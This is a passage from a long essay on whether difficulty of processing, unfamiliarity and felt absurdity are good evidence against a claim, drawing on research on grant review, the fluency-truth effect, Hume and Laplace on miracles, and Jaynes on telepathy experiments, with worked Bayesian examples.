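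Boudreau and colleagues also measured how far each proposal lay from the evaluator's own expertise, by comparing its keywords with those of the evaluator's publications. This is an indirect test of difficulty, because scientists should find proposals further from their own field harder to process. The most distant evaluators gave scores about 0.9 to 1.1 points higher than the closest ones, the opposite of what we would expect if difficulty lowered scores. Proposals were assigned at random, so differences between them can't explain this. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that experts see more of a proposal's weaknesses. Difficulty might still lower scores, but if so, expert criticism lowered them more.

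Boudreau and colleagues think very novel proposals score lower because scientists interpret unusual ideas through what they already know and so misunderstand them. That would be conceptual difficulty, but the researchers didn't test how well evaluators understood the proposals.

A general aversion to uncertainty doesn't explain the results well, because it should also have led evaluators who knew less about a field to give lower scores. Boudreau and colleagues allow that novelty might involve a special kind of uncertainty, in which nobody can estimate the probabilities. They found no sign that private interests shaped the scores, for example by leading evaluators to mark down novel work close to their own because it threatened them.

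They could not rule out that very novel proposals really are worse on average. This seems a serious possibility, because a pair of keywords may never have appeared together simply because nobody had a good reason to combine them. A reviewer who knew that such proposals usually disappoint would be right to mark them down. A standard way to combine an impression with a prior is

estimate = m + w(x − m)

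where m is the average quality of proposals of that kind, x is the reviewer's impression of this one, and w is the reliability of the impression, from 0 to 1. Suppose ordinary proposals deserve 6 on average and very novel ones 4, and a reviewer's impression of one of each is 7. If the impressions have a reliability of 0.5, the estimates should be 6.5 for the ordinary proposal and 5.5 for the novel one (own arithmetic, with invented figures). A gap of one point would be correct, and only the excess over it would be a bias. But nobody knows the true averages, and Boudreau and colleagues point out that the quality of research is hard to determine even after it is finished.

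### Creative ideas and the wish for certainty

Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo (2011), in *The bias against creativity*, tested the role of uncertainty more directly in two experiments, by changing how people felt about uncertainty while showing everyone the same idea. They suspected that people wouldn't admit to disliking creative ideas, so they measured implicit attitudes, which are harder to disguise, as well as stated ones. In the first experiment, they randomly assigned 28 people to a condition that created uncertainty and 45 to a baseline condition. The uncertainty group showed an implicit bias against creativity, compared with practicality.

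A study of 73 people can reliably detect only fairly large effects, of about two thirds of a standard deviation (own arithmetic, for an 80% chance of detection). The second experiment produced uncertainty in a different way and found the bias again. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Bias Against Creativity?*, the experiment also asked participants about a running shoe that used nanotechnology to adjust its fabric's thickness, an idea that others had rated as highly creative. People who had been led to want certainty rated the shoe as less creative, but what they said about creativity in general did not change.

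In *Why Reject Creative Ideas*, Lee, Chang and Choi (2017) start from the observation that the bias against creative ideas seems to appear when people want to reduce uncertainty, and they identify fear as one of its causes.

The description of the shoe was equally easy to read in both conditions, and people's knowledge of shoes was the same, so neither reading difficulty nor a prior about new products explains the lower ratings. This is the clearest evidence that an aversion to uncertainty can make people rate an idea lower. People were asked how creative the shoe was, so the result doesn't show that they thought it wouldn't work.

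The wording of that question also matters for the difficulty explanation. Schwarz argues that people explain difficulty in terms of whatever they are judging, so someone judging how new an idea is could reasonably take difficulty as a sign of originality. If so, and if the wish for certainty had made the shoe harder to take in, people should have rated it as more creative. Difficulty could also help a proposal when reviewers score its innovativeness and hurt it when they score its chance of success. This is only an inference from Schwarz's account, and the competition at the medical school couldn't test it because the evaluators gave a single score for impact.

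### Asking for more than one score

A single score mixes the chance that a project succeeds with how valuable it would be and how much the reviewer dislikes risk. Suppose a project has probability p of succeeding, is worth V if it does and nothing if it doesn't. Its expected value is pV, and the standard deviation of the outcome, a measure of risk, is V√(p(1 − p)). A reviewer who subtracts a tenth of the risk gives the following scores (own arithmetic, with invented figures):

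| Project | p | V | Expected value | Risk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50% | 10 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Novel | 10% | 50 | 5 | 15 | 3.5 |
| Novel, but the reviewer puts p at 5% because it is hard to follow | 5% | 50 | 2.5 | 10.9 | 1.4 |

If reviewers stated p and V separately, researchers could see where a low score came from. A reviewer who dislikes risk would give the novel project the same 10% chance as a reviewer who doesn't, and would lower only the final score. That caution makes little sense for an organisation that funds many projects. If it funds 100 independent novel projects like this one, the total expected value is 500 and the total risk is only 150. Subtracting a tenth of the risk therefore lowers the value by 3%, compared with 30% for a single project (own arithmetic).

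The stated probabilities wouldn't show whether 10% is a sound prior or whether 5% is an effect of difficulty. To find out, researchers would need to know how the projects turned out, including the low-scoring ones that funders normally reject. A funder could choose some projects by lottery and track all of their outcomes. If reviewers weigh novelty correctly, about 10% of the projects they rate at 10% should succeed, among both novel and ordinary projects. If novel projects succeed more often than predicted and ordinary ones don't, the reviewers are penalising novelty too much.

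The researchers could test whether difficulty causes the excess by giving half of the reviewers a clearer version of each proposal with no new facts or references. A rise in the stated probabilities would show that difficulty matters. But a clearer text may also help reviewers notice weaknesses, as the experts at the medical school apparently did, so the probabilities might fall for the worst proposals and rise for the best. The average over all proposals could then stay the same.

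## Whether unfamiliarity is evidence that a claim is false

Reviewers who mark down a proposal because it is hard to follow, and then notice this, should raise their estimate. Some people would extend that advice to strange claims in general. Their argument for discounting felt absurdity has four steps:

1. Novel conclusions are harder to process than familiar ones.
2. Difficulty of processing lowers how true people judge a claim to be.
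3. Among novel claims, difficulty does not track falsehood.
4. So people disbelieve novel conclusions more than they should, and ought to correct for it.

Experiments with repeated trivia support the idea that familiar claims are easier to process, though a novel claim in plain words, such as that the Earth is a perfect square, can also be very easy to read. Experiments only partly support the idea that people are more likely to believe claims that are easier to process. Repetition reliably raises belief, but other ways of making a statement easier to process often don't.

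*Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* (Schmidt and Heck, 2026) describes the results for print contrast as mixed. In two online studies by Aktepe and Heck, people read high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them truer, according to the University of Marburg's *Neue Publikation* (2025).

The claim that hard-to-process statements are no more likely to be false than easy ones has been tested much less. If they are more likely to be false, people who distrust them are using a reasonable cue and have less to correct.

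### A defence of judging by ease

Reber and Unkelbach defend the opposite view, that ease of processing is a good guide to truth. They borrow their standard from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if the mental process behind it produces true beliefs often enough. For Reber and Unkelbach, often enough means more often than chance, which is more than half the time for true-or-false questions.

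On this standard, people needn't know why the process works. Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked students whether San Diego or San Antonio had more inhabitants. German students, who often knew only San Diego, did better than American students, who knew both cities. Newspapers write more about large cities, so a city the Germans had never heard of was probably the smaller one. Reber and Unkelbach think the Germans were justified in choosing the city they recognised. Hertwig, Herzog and colleagues (*Fluency Heuristic*, 2008) similarly found in four experiments that how easily people retrieve something from memory can be a guide to real-world quantities.

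For statements, Reber and Unkelbach start from Bayes' rule:

P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) / [P(fluent | true) × P(true) + P(fluent | false) × P(false)]

They count only statements a person has met before, and they assume that meeting a statement makes it equally fluent whether it is true or false. The two probabilities of being fluent then cancel, which leaves

P(true | fluent) = P(true)

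A statement that is easy to process is therefore more likely to be true than false if more than half of the statements the person has met are true. They add that ease of processing would be an even better cue to truth if repetition increased it less for false statements, because these fit badly with what people know.

They admit that there is no direct evidence on what proportion of the statements people encounter are true, but they give reasons to think it is high. Speakers usually say what they believe. There are many possible false figures for the height of the Great Pyramid and only one true one, so people should hear the true one most often. A comparison of cancer information on Wikipedia with a professional database found errors in fewer than 2% of cases in both.

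How often people are right also depends on how much they rely on ease:

P(accurate) = P(true) × P(judged true) + P(false) × P(judged false)

In an experiment by Unkelbach and Stahl, 71 students judged that 58.7% of the statements they had encountered half an hour earlier were true. Reber and Unkelbach round this to 60% and assume that 90% of the statements a person has encountered are true. Out of 100 such statements, people would then correctly accept 54 of the 90 true ones and correctly reject 4 of the 10 false ones. They would be right 58% of the time, which is better than chance.

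Writing t for the share of statements that are true and j for the share people call true, the formula becomes (own arithmetic)

P(accurate) = ½ + 2(t − ½)(j − ½)

With t at 0.9 and j at 0.6, the gain over chance is 2 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 8 percentage points. If most of the statements were false, t − ½ would be negative and the same habit would do worse than chance. Reber and Unkelbach recognise this danger in advertising and political campaigns, where people repeat false claims on purpose.

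People seem to respond somewhat to the share of statements that are true. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* cites work by Jalbert in which the truth effect was much larger when experimenters did not tell participants what share of the statements was true. Participants who knew that many statements were false may have trusted familiarity less.

Judging by ease can also beat chance and still make someone who knows the subject less accurate. Suppose a person would be right 95% of the time using their knowledge, but judges a fifth of the statements by ease and calls all of those true. If 90% of those statements are true, the person's overall accuracy drops to 94% (own arithmetic). Going by ease helps only people whose other ways of judging are right less often than familiar statements are true.

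### Claims people meet for the first time

The calculation cannot justify disbelief in new claims, because it leaves them out. Reber and Unkelbach acknowledge this, and mention that authoritarian governments suppress true statements so that people won't become familiar with them. They also report that two sets of experiments found new statements slightly harder to believe, but that this effect was small compared with the advantage of familiar statements.

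Reber and Unkelbach's accuracy formula can also be applied to new statements. Suppose, with invented figures, that people call 40% of new statements true, whether or not they are true. If 10% of those statements are true, people are right 58% of the time, and their scepticism meets the reliabilist standard. If 90% are true, they are right only 42% of the time (own arithmetic). Reber and Unkelbach expect familiar statements to be true partly because speakers usually say what they believe. That reason applies equally to statements people hear for the first time, so someone who distrusts every new statement from an honest speaker would fail the standard that justifies trusting familiar ones.

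A reviewer of Reber and Unkelbach's paper instead considered all possible statements, most of which are false and have never been uttered. The reviewer's example, given in a footnote to the paper, assumes that 1 in 1,000 statements is true, and that a true statement is fluent with probability 1/3 and a false one with probability 1/1,000. Repetition is the source of ease in this analysis, so "fluent" amounts to "familiar".

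In whole numbers, the example has 3 million possible statements, of which 3,000 are true, and 1,000 of those are familiar. Of the 2,997,000 false statements, 2,997 are familiar. A familiar statement is therefore true in 1,000 cases out of 3,997, or about 1 in 4, compared with 1 in 1,000 for all statements.

The reviewer did not calculate the effect of unfamiliarity, but it follows from the same numbers. Of the 2,996,003 unfamiliar statements, 2,000 are true, or about 1 in 1,500 (own arithmetic). Having heard a claim multiplies the odds that it is true by 333, while not having heard it multiplies them by about two thirds. On these numbers, unfamiliarity is only weak evidence against a claim, whereas familiarity is strong evidence for one.

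This happens because only about 1.3 in every 1,000 statements in the example are familiar. A statement will probably be unfamiliar whether or not it is true, so its unfamiliarity is little evidence either way.

The starting figure of 1 in 1,000 doesn't apply to the claims people argue about. By the time people wonder whether to believe a new claim, someone has usually asserted it, and people assert only a tiny and unusual selection of possible statements. The useful question is how much unfamiliarity should count against a claim that someone has asserted.

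### When one would have heard

Let h be the probability that a person would already have heard a claim if it were true, and f the probability that they would have heard it if it were false. The likelihood ratios are

heard before: h / f
not heard before: (1 − h) / (1 − f)

If false claims of the kind rarely circulate, f is close to zero and the second ratio is close to 1 − h. Unfamiliarity then counts heavily only if h is close to 1. The table keeps f at the reviewer's 1 in 1,000 and changes h (own arithmetic):

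| Chance of having heard the claim if true (h) | Odds multiplied by, if heard | Odds multiplied by, if not heard | Unheard claim that started at 50% | Unheard claim that started at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.99 | 49.8% | 1 in 1,010 |
| 33% | 333 | 0.67 | 40% | 1 in 1,500 |
| 90% | 900 | 0.10 | 9% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 99% | 990 | 0.01 | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |

A new result in a specialised field belongs in the top row for almost everyone, and a conclusion someone has only just reached has an h of zero for everyone else. A cure for the common cold belongs in the bottom row because it would be so widely reported, so never having heard of one is a good reason to doubt a claim that it exists.

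The asymmetry can also go the other way. Suppose fans of a sports team hear about 99% of genuine trades of star players, but also hear rumours of half the trades that never happen. Hearing about a trade then only doubles its odds, while not hearing about it divides them by 50 (own arithmetic). If false claims circulate more widely than true ones, unfamiliarity slightly favours a claim. For example, if people hear 10% of true claims and 30% of false ones, the probability that an unheard claim is true rises from 50% to 56% (own arithmetic). Corneille and colleagues assume people believe that false claims circulate more widely than true ones on social media.

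The philosopher Sanford Goldberg wrote about inferring that a claim is false from not having heard it in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, set out his five conditions for this inference to be reliable. The person must rely on a source, the source must cover the subject reliably, it must have had enough time to find out and report, it must not have reported the claim, and the person must be likely to have received the report if there had been one.

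Pedersen and Kallestrup then defend a version of the slogan that absence of evidence is evidence of absence. They argue that if, for a high proportion of claims on a subject, a person's source gives them evidence for a claim if and only if it is true, then lacking good enough evidence to justify believing a claim on that subject is good enough evidence to justify believing it is false. In the terms used here, h is high and f is low for such a source.

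Unfamiliarity is almost worthless as evidence against a recent discovery, but it is good evidence against one supposedly made ten years ago. If news of a true claim has a 20% chance of reaching someone in any given year, the chance that they have heard it, h, is 20% after one year, 49% after three and 89% after ten. If false claims of this kind hardly ever circulate, not having heard the claim multiplies its odds of being true by 0.8, 0.51 and 0.11 respectively (own arithmetic).

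People do take some account of h. Gentner and Collins (1981), in *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, describe a man who was certain he had never shaken hands with Richard Nixon because it was "not something that one would forget". They had 14 students rate how likely various experiences were, from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly). One question was whether a niece who had seen an oriole and a starling had also seen a robin. In some versions, she didn't remember seeing a robin.

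On average, such a lack of memory lowered the ratings from 1.26 to −0.78. The drop was 3.36 points for memorable things such as robins and only 0.71 for less memorable ones such as wrens (own calculation). The average rating was also lower when the person who couldn't remember was an expert on the subject (−1.46) than when they were a novice (−0.10). The sample was tiny and the questions concerned personal memories, but the students seem to have understood that a gap in someone's knowledge means more when that person would be expected to know.

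Someone can follow this rule and still overestimate h. A writer in the Illinois Times told a friend that extreme poverty had fallen sharply around the world over the past two decades. The friend denied it, because he thought he would have heard about it by now. The fall had received relatively little news coverage, so h was much lower than he supposed. News coverage is also a poor guide to what is common. Reber and Unkelbach cite a study finding that stomach cancer killed about five times as many people as homicide, although the media covered homicide far more.

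People who misjudge h in this way have trouble correcting the mistake themselves. *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure* (2020) describes how relying on coverage can justify dismissing a surprising claim with minimal discussion. If the friend had asked for the figures, he would have found out that his sources had missed something, but he treated his unfamiliarity as decisive and so had no reason to ask.

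### Whether difficulty tracks falsehood among new claims

Unfamiliarity cannot help someone choose between two claims that are equally new to them and that they would have been equally likely to hear if true. If one is harder to process, something other than unfamiliarity must be the cause, and whether the difficulty is evidence that the claim is false depends on that cause.

Difficulty caused by faint print, long words or a technical subject has no obvious connection with whether a claim is false. A claim in physics is hard for most readers whether it is true or not. Nahon and colleagues found that true statements felt easier to read only when participants knew which were true, which suggests that ease provides no information about whether a claim is true when a person has no relevant knowledge.

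But difficulty can also come from a clash between a claim and the person's other beliefs, or between parts of the claim itself. Reber and Unkelbach cite experiments in which people processed three related words more easily than three unrelated ones, even when they didn't notice the relation. They conclude that difficulty is a sign of incoherence, and that a statement that is hard to process is therefore less likely to be true, because contradictory statements can't all be true. This applies equally to new and old claims, so the third step of the argument is false as a general statement.

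However, when a claim clashes with a person's beliefs, at least one of them is false, and it may be a belief rather than the claim, as in Stütz's case. The difficulty of processing such a claim is therefore evidence against it only to the extent that the person's beliefs are reliable.

Greifeneder, Bless and Scholl (2013), in *About swift defaults and sophisticated safety nets*, expect ease of processing to be a better guide for experts than for novices, because it draws on everything a person has learned about a subject. They knew of no experiment that had tested this directly, and they report that experts rely on ease less than novices do. If their expectation is right, an expert's difficulty in making sense of a claim in their own field deserves more weight than an outsider's.

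The correction in the fourth step should therefore be smaller than it first appears. Suppose someone halves the odds of a claim because they have never heard it before. On the reviewer's numbers, they should have multiplied the odds by two thirds, so the disfluency penalty is only the remaining factor of three quarters. Multiplying their odds by 4/3 corrects for it and turns a judgement of 10% into about 13%. But if they would have heard the claim with 90% probability had it been true, they should have divided its odds by ten, so halving them leaves their belief too high (own arithmetic). The advice to believe unfamiliar claims more is wrong for such claims.

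A rule telling people to raise their estimate of every strange claim by the same amount would not account for this, or for the possibility that people overrate familiar claims and judge new ones about right. The small effects on new statements make that possibility quite plausible.

### Does a belief's origin matter?

Some people will object to the whole argument on the grounds that explaining why someone disbelieves a claim does nothing to show that the claim is true. Philosophers call the mistake of judging a belief true or false by where it came from the genetic fallacy. Someone might reject perpetual motion machines only because the drawings are hard to follow, but such machines still don't work.

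Judgments based on ease of recall can be right more often than not, even though they sometimes mislead. Greifeneder and colleagues illustrate this with a study in which Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether more English words begin with "r" or have "r" as their third letter. Most people chose the beginning, because words are easier to recall by their first letter, but more words have "r" in third place. Yet of the 22 consonants in the comparison, 14 are more common in first place and only eight in third, so someone who always trusted ease of recall would be right about 64% of them (own arithmetic). Greifeneder and colleagues point out that researchers choose cases in which ease misleads, because errors show most clearly that people are relying on it. The error rate in experiments is therefore a poor guide to the error rate in ordinary life.

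The objection is right that the origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true, but disbelief can still be unjustified because of its origin. Reliabilists hold that whether a belief is justified depends on the process that produced it. If that process doesn't tend to separate true claims from false ones, nobody should be confident in a belief that rests on it alone, even if the belief happens to be true.

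One difficulty with this answer is that the process behind any belief can be described in several ways. Someone who disbelieves a new claim in economics because it feels wrong is judging claims by how easy they are to process, which may be reliable across everything they hear. But they are also judging new claims this way, and new claims in economics, and these narrower habits may not be reliable. Reber and Unkelbach's result concerns only familiar statements, so it can't show that either narrower habit is reliable.

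People who learn that a claim's difficulty influenced their judgement should return to the estimate their other evidence supports. Suppose someone gives a claim a 5% chance of being true, then learns that confusing wording led them to halve its odds. Without that influence, their odds would have been 2 to 19, or about 10% (own arithmetic). The discovery gives them no reason to raise their estimate further, because confusing wording would have lowered it whether or not the claim was true.

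People who believe strange claims should also examine where their beliefs came from. Someone who joins a group that discusses an unusual idea every week will soon find it easy to process, and the truth effect will make it seem more likely to them. How easy the idea feels may make a believer who has heard it five hundred times too confident and a sceptic who has heard it once too doubtful. The believer should correct for this as much as the sceptic, because ease of processing doesn't show whether the idea is true.

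## Felt absurdity as a prior on extraordinary claims

A claim can still seem absurd after a person has allowed for bad print, awkward wording and unfamiliarity. The remaining feeling comes from a sense, built up over years, of which things happen and which don't. The best case for trusting felt absurdity treats that sense as a rough prior probability and rests on the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.

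### From miracles to a maxim

*Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* (Deming, 2016) traces the maxim to eighteenth-century disputes about miracles. The clergyman Arthur Ashley Sykes wrote in 1740 that strange facts lose credibility without extraordinary proof, though he thought that fulfilled prophecies supplied such proof for the Bible. The philosopher David Hume, in his essay on miracles, used the principle to argue against every report of a miracle. A miracle breaks a law of nature, and people believe in the law because experience has never contradicted it. That same experience is therefore evidence against any report of an exception, such as Hume's example of a piece of lead that stays in the air when someone lets go of it.

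On Deming's reading, the listener should count the observations for and against a claim. If people have seen lead fall a million times, it would take a million and one sightings of floating lead to make the claim that lead floats credible. This can't be right as it stands, because it gives a careful observation no more weight than a glimpse. Bayes' rule avoids this problem by weighting each observation by its strength as evidence.

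The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote early in the nineteenth century that the more extraordinary an event is, the stronger the proof it needs. He defined an extraordinary event as one that belongs to a very small class, and imagined an urn of a million balls, all white except one. Suppose a witness who errs 1% of the time draws a ball and says that it is black. The prior odds are about 1 to 1,000,000. He would say "black" 99% of the time if the ball were black and 1% of the time if it were white, so the likelihood ratio is 99:

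1/1,000,000 × 99 ≈ 1/10,000

In a million draws, the witness would report the black ball correctly about once and wrongly about 10,000 times (own arithmetic). A listener who thinks "he must have made a mistake" is therefore almost certainly right, even though the witness is 99% accurate.

The claim that Hume's lead floated can start from the same odds. If something has happened *n* times without exception, and we know nothing else about it, Laplace's formula gives the chance of an exception next time as 1/(*n* + 2), which is about one in a million after lead has fallen a million times. A few independent witnesses could overcome those odds. Three witnesses, each with a likelihood ratio of 99, would multiply the odds by about 970,000 and bring the claim's probability close to 50%, and a fourth would raise the odds to about 96 to 1 (own arithmetic). This calculation holds only if the witnesses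 are independent, and the same conjuring trick could fool all four.

The astronomer Carl Sagan made the maxim famous in 1979, in a book that discussed levitation, astral projection and the idea that razor blades stay sharp inside a pyramid. He never defined "extraordinary", and Deming complains that people have since used the maxim against anything outside the mainstream, though Sagan himself thought scientists' opposition to novelty was as much of a problem as the public's gullibility. In 2007 a group of geologists proposed that a comet or asteroid had struck North America 12,900 years ago and caused a sudden cold period. They had some physical evidence, including iridium and glass spherules in sediment of the right age, but critics still called it an extraordinary claim and worried that "spectacular stories" would use up science's credibility. Large objects have hit the Earth before, so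 the prior for another impact is much higher than the prior for levitation.

Deming wants to reserve "extraordinary" for claims that a huge number of observations, made in identical circumstances, directly contradict. Ten million falling stones are not evidence against an aeroplane, because stones have no engines or wings. He is right that a merely novel claim differs from a contradicted one, and felt absurdity doesn't separate the two well. But his condition is too strict. Every perpetual motion machine differs from earlier ones in some detail, so on his rule the earlier failures wouldn't count against the next machine. He applies this reasoning to cold fusion, where a single changed parameter turns a record of a thousand failures and one success into "one-to-zero in favor". Past cases should count more the more closely they resemble the new one, and people who judge that resemblance by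 surface features will sometimes get it wrong, as Yudkowsky's balloon shows.

### When the claim is the evidence

Suppose the million balls are numbered, and the same witness says he drew ball 417,202. The prior probability is again one in a million, but this time we should believe him. When he errs, he could name any of 999,999 wrong numbers, so he would falsely report this one only about once in 100 million draws of other balls. The likelihood ratio is about 99 million, so the odds that he is right are 99 to 1 (own arithmetic). The witness and the prior are the same as in Laplace's case, but he is far less likely to make this particular report if it is false.

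The title of Hanson's 2007 paper, *When Do Extraordinary Claims Give Extraordinary Evidence?* (as given in LessWrong's *Extraordinary evidence*), suggests a reply to the maxim, that making an extraordinary claim can itself provide the evidence it needs. The forum post *Strong evidence is common* makes a similar point with everyday examples. If someone tells you that they can juggle, that is massive evidence that they can, because hardly anyone who can't juggle claims to. The post also says that becoming 50% sure of being among the top 1% of stock traders takes evidence of 200 to 1, which might be easy to get. Evidence of 99 to 1 would be enough (own arithmetic).

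The reply has a limit, though. If people make a certain kind of claim at rate *f* when it is false, hearing the claim can multiply its odds by at most 1/*f*, even if everyone who has the ability or experience reports it. Suppose one person in a thousand falsely claims to read minds (an invented figure). Hearing someone make the claim then raises its odds at most a thousandfold, so a claim that began at one in a billion reaches at most about one in a million.

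This may also explain why people react more strongly to Yudkowsky's little blue man when the story comes with a request for their wallet. Someone who wants your money has an obvious reason to lie, so the claim has a higher *f* as well as a lower prior, which makes a stronger reaction reasonable.

### Evidence that is too good

*Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of a probability textbook by the physicist E. T. Jaynes, examines a case in which the reported evidence for telepathy was very strong. In an experiment that Soal and Bateman reported in 1954, Gloria Stewart guessed 37,100 cards, with a one in five chance of being right each time. Chance alone would produce about 7,420 correct guesses, with a standard deviation of 77. She reportedly got 9,410 right (25.4%), which is 25.8 standard deviations above chance.

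If the only possible explanations are luck and a telepathic ability to guess right 25.4% of the time, the data favour telepathy by about 10^136 to 1 (my calculation from Jaynes's formula). Even someone who began with odds of a billion to one against telepathy would end up virtually certain of it. Jaynes remarks that a believer who does this calculation will be angry and dismayed when other people still doubt.

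The doubters are right, he argues, because luck and telepathy aren't the only options. Somebody may have kept the records badly, Mrs Stewart may have used a little mirror, or the experimenters may have left out her bad days or invented the whole thing. Jaynes calls all of these "deception", whether or not anyone intended it. With *P* for prior probability, *L* for the probability of the reported data, and t, c and d for telepathy, chance and deception,

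P(telepathy | data) = P_t L_t / (P_t L_t + P_c L_c + P_d L_d)

Chance makes the data so improbable that its term vanishes. Deception could have produced the same report about as easily as telepathy, so L_d is roughly equal to L_t, and they cancel:

P(telepathy | data) ≈ P_t / (P_t + P_d)

The score has dropped out of the formula. However impressive it is, it can't raise the probability of telepathy above the limit that the two priors set. Jaynes puts his own prior odds for extrasensory perception at 1 to 10 billion. If we add an invented prior of 1 in 1,000 for deception, the probabilities change as follows as the data grow stronger (own arithmetic):

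| Data favour telepathy or deception over chance by | Chance | Deception | Telepathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no data) | 99.9% | 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1,000 | 50% | 50% | 1 in 20 million |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 1 in 10 million |
| 10^136 | almost 0 | almost 100% | 1 in 10 million |

The data made telepathy a thousand times more probable, but they did the same for deception, which had a much higher prior probability. Successes beyond the third row add nothing. Jaynes also shows that a common textbook approximation would have exaggerated the odds against chance by more than eight orders of magnitude, though the error wouldn't have mattered for this purpose.

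Laplace had noticed the effect in testimony about miracles. He wrote that people who tell such stories reduce the belief they hope to inspire, because the stories make it very probable that the tellers are mistaken or lying. In Mrs Stewart's case, Jaynes supports this suspicion by citing two later works with additional evidence of deception.

The same limit applies to Hume's lead. If there is one chance in a thousand that a single trick would fool every witness, a hundred witnesses can multiply the odds by at most about a thousand (own arithmetic). They would raise the probability of a one-in-a-million claim only to about one in a thousand, less than four truly independent witnesses would.

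Jaynes's formula doesn't specify which prior a reader should have. A reader who gives telepathy a prior of 1% and deception 0.1% will be 91% sure of telepathy after the same experiment (own arithmetic). The two readers disagree more after the experiment than before, though both have applied Bayes' rule correctly. Bringing them to agreement would take evidence that telepathy predicts and deception doesn't.

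Meehl and Scriven raised an older objection to inferring fraud from impossibility in *Compatibility of Science and ESP*. They were answering Price, who had argued in Hume's manner that fraud was the better explanation because telepathy conflicts with modern science. They replied that this argument has no basis if telepathy doesn't conflict with science, and that if science may be incomplete or wrong, the conflict doesn't justify accusing experimenters in advance. They compared Price to a man who called Michelson and Morley liars for reporting a result that the physics of their day couldn't accommodate.

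The comparison with Michelson and Morley shows that a conflict with theory isn't enough to dismiss a result as fraud. Jaynes avoids this objection because he compares the probability of fraud with the probability that the theory is incomplete. Michelson and Morley's result was a surprise, but other physicists could repeat the measurement, so fraud was unlikely. Price needed to show that fraud was more probable than a gap in the theory, and calling telepathy impossible doesn't show that.

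### True claims that the prior held back

Jaynes writes that others applied this reasoning to his own work. In 1987 his student G. L. Bretthorst completed a thesis that used Bayesian methods to estimate the frequencies in signals, such as those from nuclear magnetic resonance. The new method resolved frequencies orders of magnitude better than the standard one. Jaynes thinks other researchers would have believed them at once if they had claimed a 50% improvement. Because the claim was so much larger, their colleagues thought it more likely that Jaynes and Bretthorst were charlatans.

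They won acceptance by presenting many numerical analyses and by giving away the computer programs, so that doubters could test the method on any data they liked. The programs may have mattered more, since a bogus method would probably fail on a doubter's own data, so each success was evidence against deception. If the prior odds were 1 to 100 that the method was as good as they said and not a sham, and a sham would pass one user's test in 20, two independent successes would raise the odds to 4 to 1 (own arithmetic, with invented figures).

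Falling stones were a similar case on a larger scale. Jaynes says that in Laplace's youth educated people dismissed meteorites as ignorant folklore, until the fall at L'Aigle convinced even Laplace. He argues that knowledge of mechanics made the idea seem preposterous, while uneducated people, always "avid for the marvellous", happened to be right. That is unfair to the earlier witnesses, who were reporting what they had seen rather than guessing. The L'Aigle fall was more convincing than their reports because it left so many stones on the ground for anyone to pick up that no reasonable theory of error or deception could account for them.

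In both cases the low prior delayed a true belief but didn't prevent it, because evidence arrived that bore on the rival explanations. It is harder to know how many true claims were never accepted because no such evidence arrived.

### Claims that nobody tests

Scientists can't test every claim. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi defended those who reject claims without a test, and he thought they couldn't work any other way. Even the most original researcher, he wrote, must take some of an existing framework for granted. Stefania Ruzsits Jha explains that, for Polanyi, scientists judge plausibility by their shared conception of how things are, and these judgements guide theorists in choosing what to work on and referees in deciding what to accept. According to Norman Sheppard, Polanyi likewise held that an apparent refutation of a theory is never totally decisive, because the experiment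 may be faulty or someone may have derived the wrong prediction.

A hypothetical example shows what scientists gain and lose by screening claims for plausibility. Suppose researchers put forward 1,000 claims a year, of which 10 are true, and laboratories can test 10. If laboratories choose at random, they will confirm one true claim every ten years on average. Now suppose referees find 200 of the claims plausible, including 8 of the 10 true ones. If laboratories test 10 of those 200, they will confirm a true claim every two and a half years on average, which is four times as often. But each year the two true claims that seemed implausible will go untested unless their supporters find a way to test them.

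This is a strong defence of leaving strange claims untested, but it doesn't justify saying with certainty that they are false. In the example, 1 in 400 of the 800 discarded claims is true, compared with 1 in 25 of the others. That difference is a good reason to spend the money on the others. The defence also works only if the referees judge plausibility better than chance.

### How much information the feeling carries

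A likelihood ratio measures how informative a feeling of absurdity is. If 10% of true claims and 50% of false ones strike people as absurd, the feeling divides the odds that a claim is true by five, so a claim with a 10% chance of being true drops to about 2% (own arithmetic).

Published psychology findings are one place to look, because other researchers have repeated many of the experiments. Deming reports that when the Open Science Collaboration did this in 2015, only 47% of the original effects lay within the 95% confidence interval of the repeated result, and that the collaboration partly blamed a preference for novelty over replication. Bayes' rule explains why surprising findings should be wrong more often. Suppose experimenters detect 80% of real effects and mistakenly report an effect in 5% of the cases where there is none. If half of the ideas they test are true, about 94% of their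 positive results are correct. If they test surprising ideas, of which only 10% are true, about 64% are correct (own arithmetic). Journals that prefer surprising results will therefore publish more wrong ones, even if every experimenter is honest and careful.

Deming instead thinks scientists use the maxim to suppress new ideas while demanding too little evidence for ordinary ones, which may be no more reproducible. A failure rate of about half suggests that a finding's seeming normal is only weak evidence that it will replicate, but it doesn't show that strange findings replicate more often.

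Long-range forecasts of technology are a harsher test, since many of them sounded strange and enough time has passed to check them. The software engineer Dan Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, graded the predictions of people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. For most of them he found too few precise predictions to give a percentage, and he could score only three:

| Forecaster | Share of predictions correct |
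|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil (inventor) | 7% |
| Michio Kaku (physicist) | 3% |
| Patrick Dixon (business writer) | 10% |

An entrepreneur had credited Kurzweil with 86% accuracy, but Luu counted 4 correct predictions out of 59, or 7 out of 62 on a more generous choice of what to include. The failed predictions include many that a sceptical reader might have laughed at. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to human life expectancy every year. Alvin Toffler expected people to colonise the ocean long before 2000, and the physicist Gerard O'Neill expected many space colonies by about 2010.

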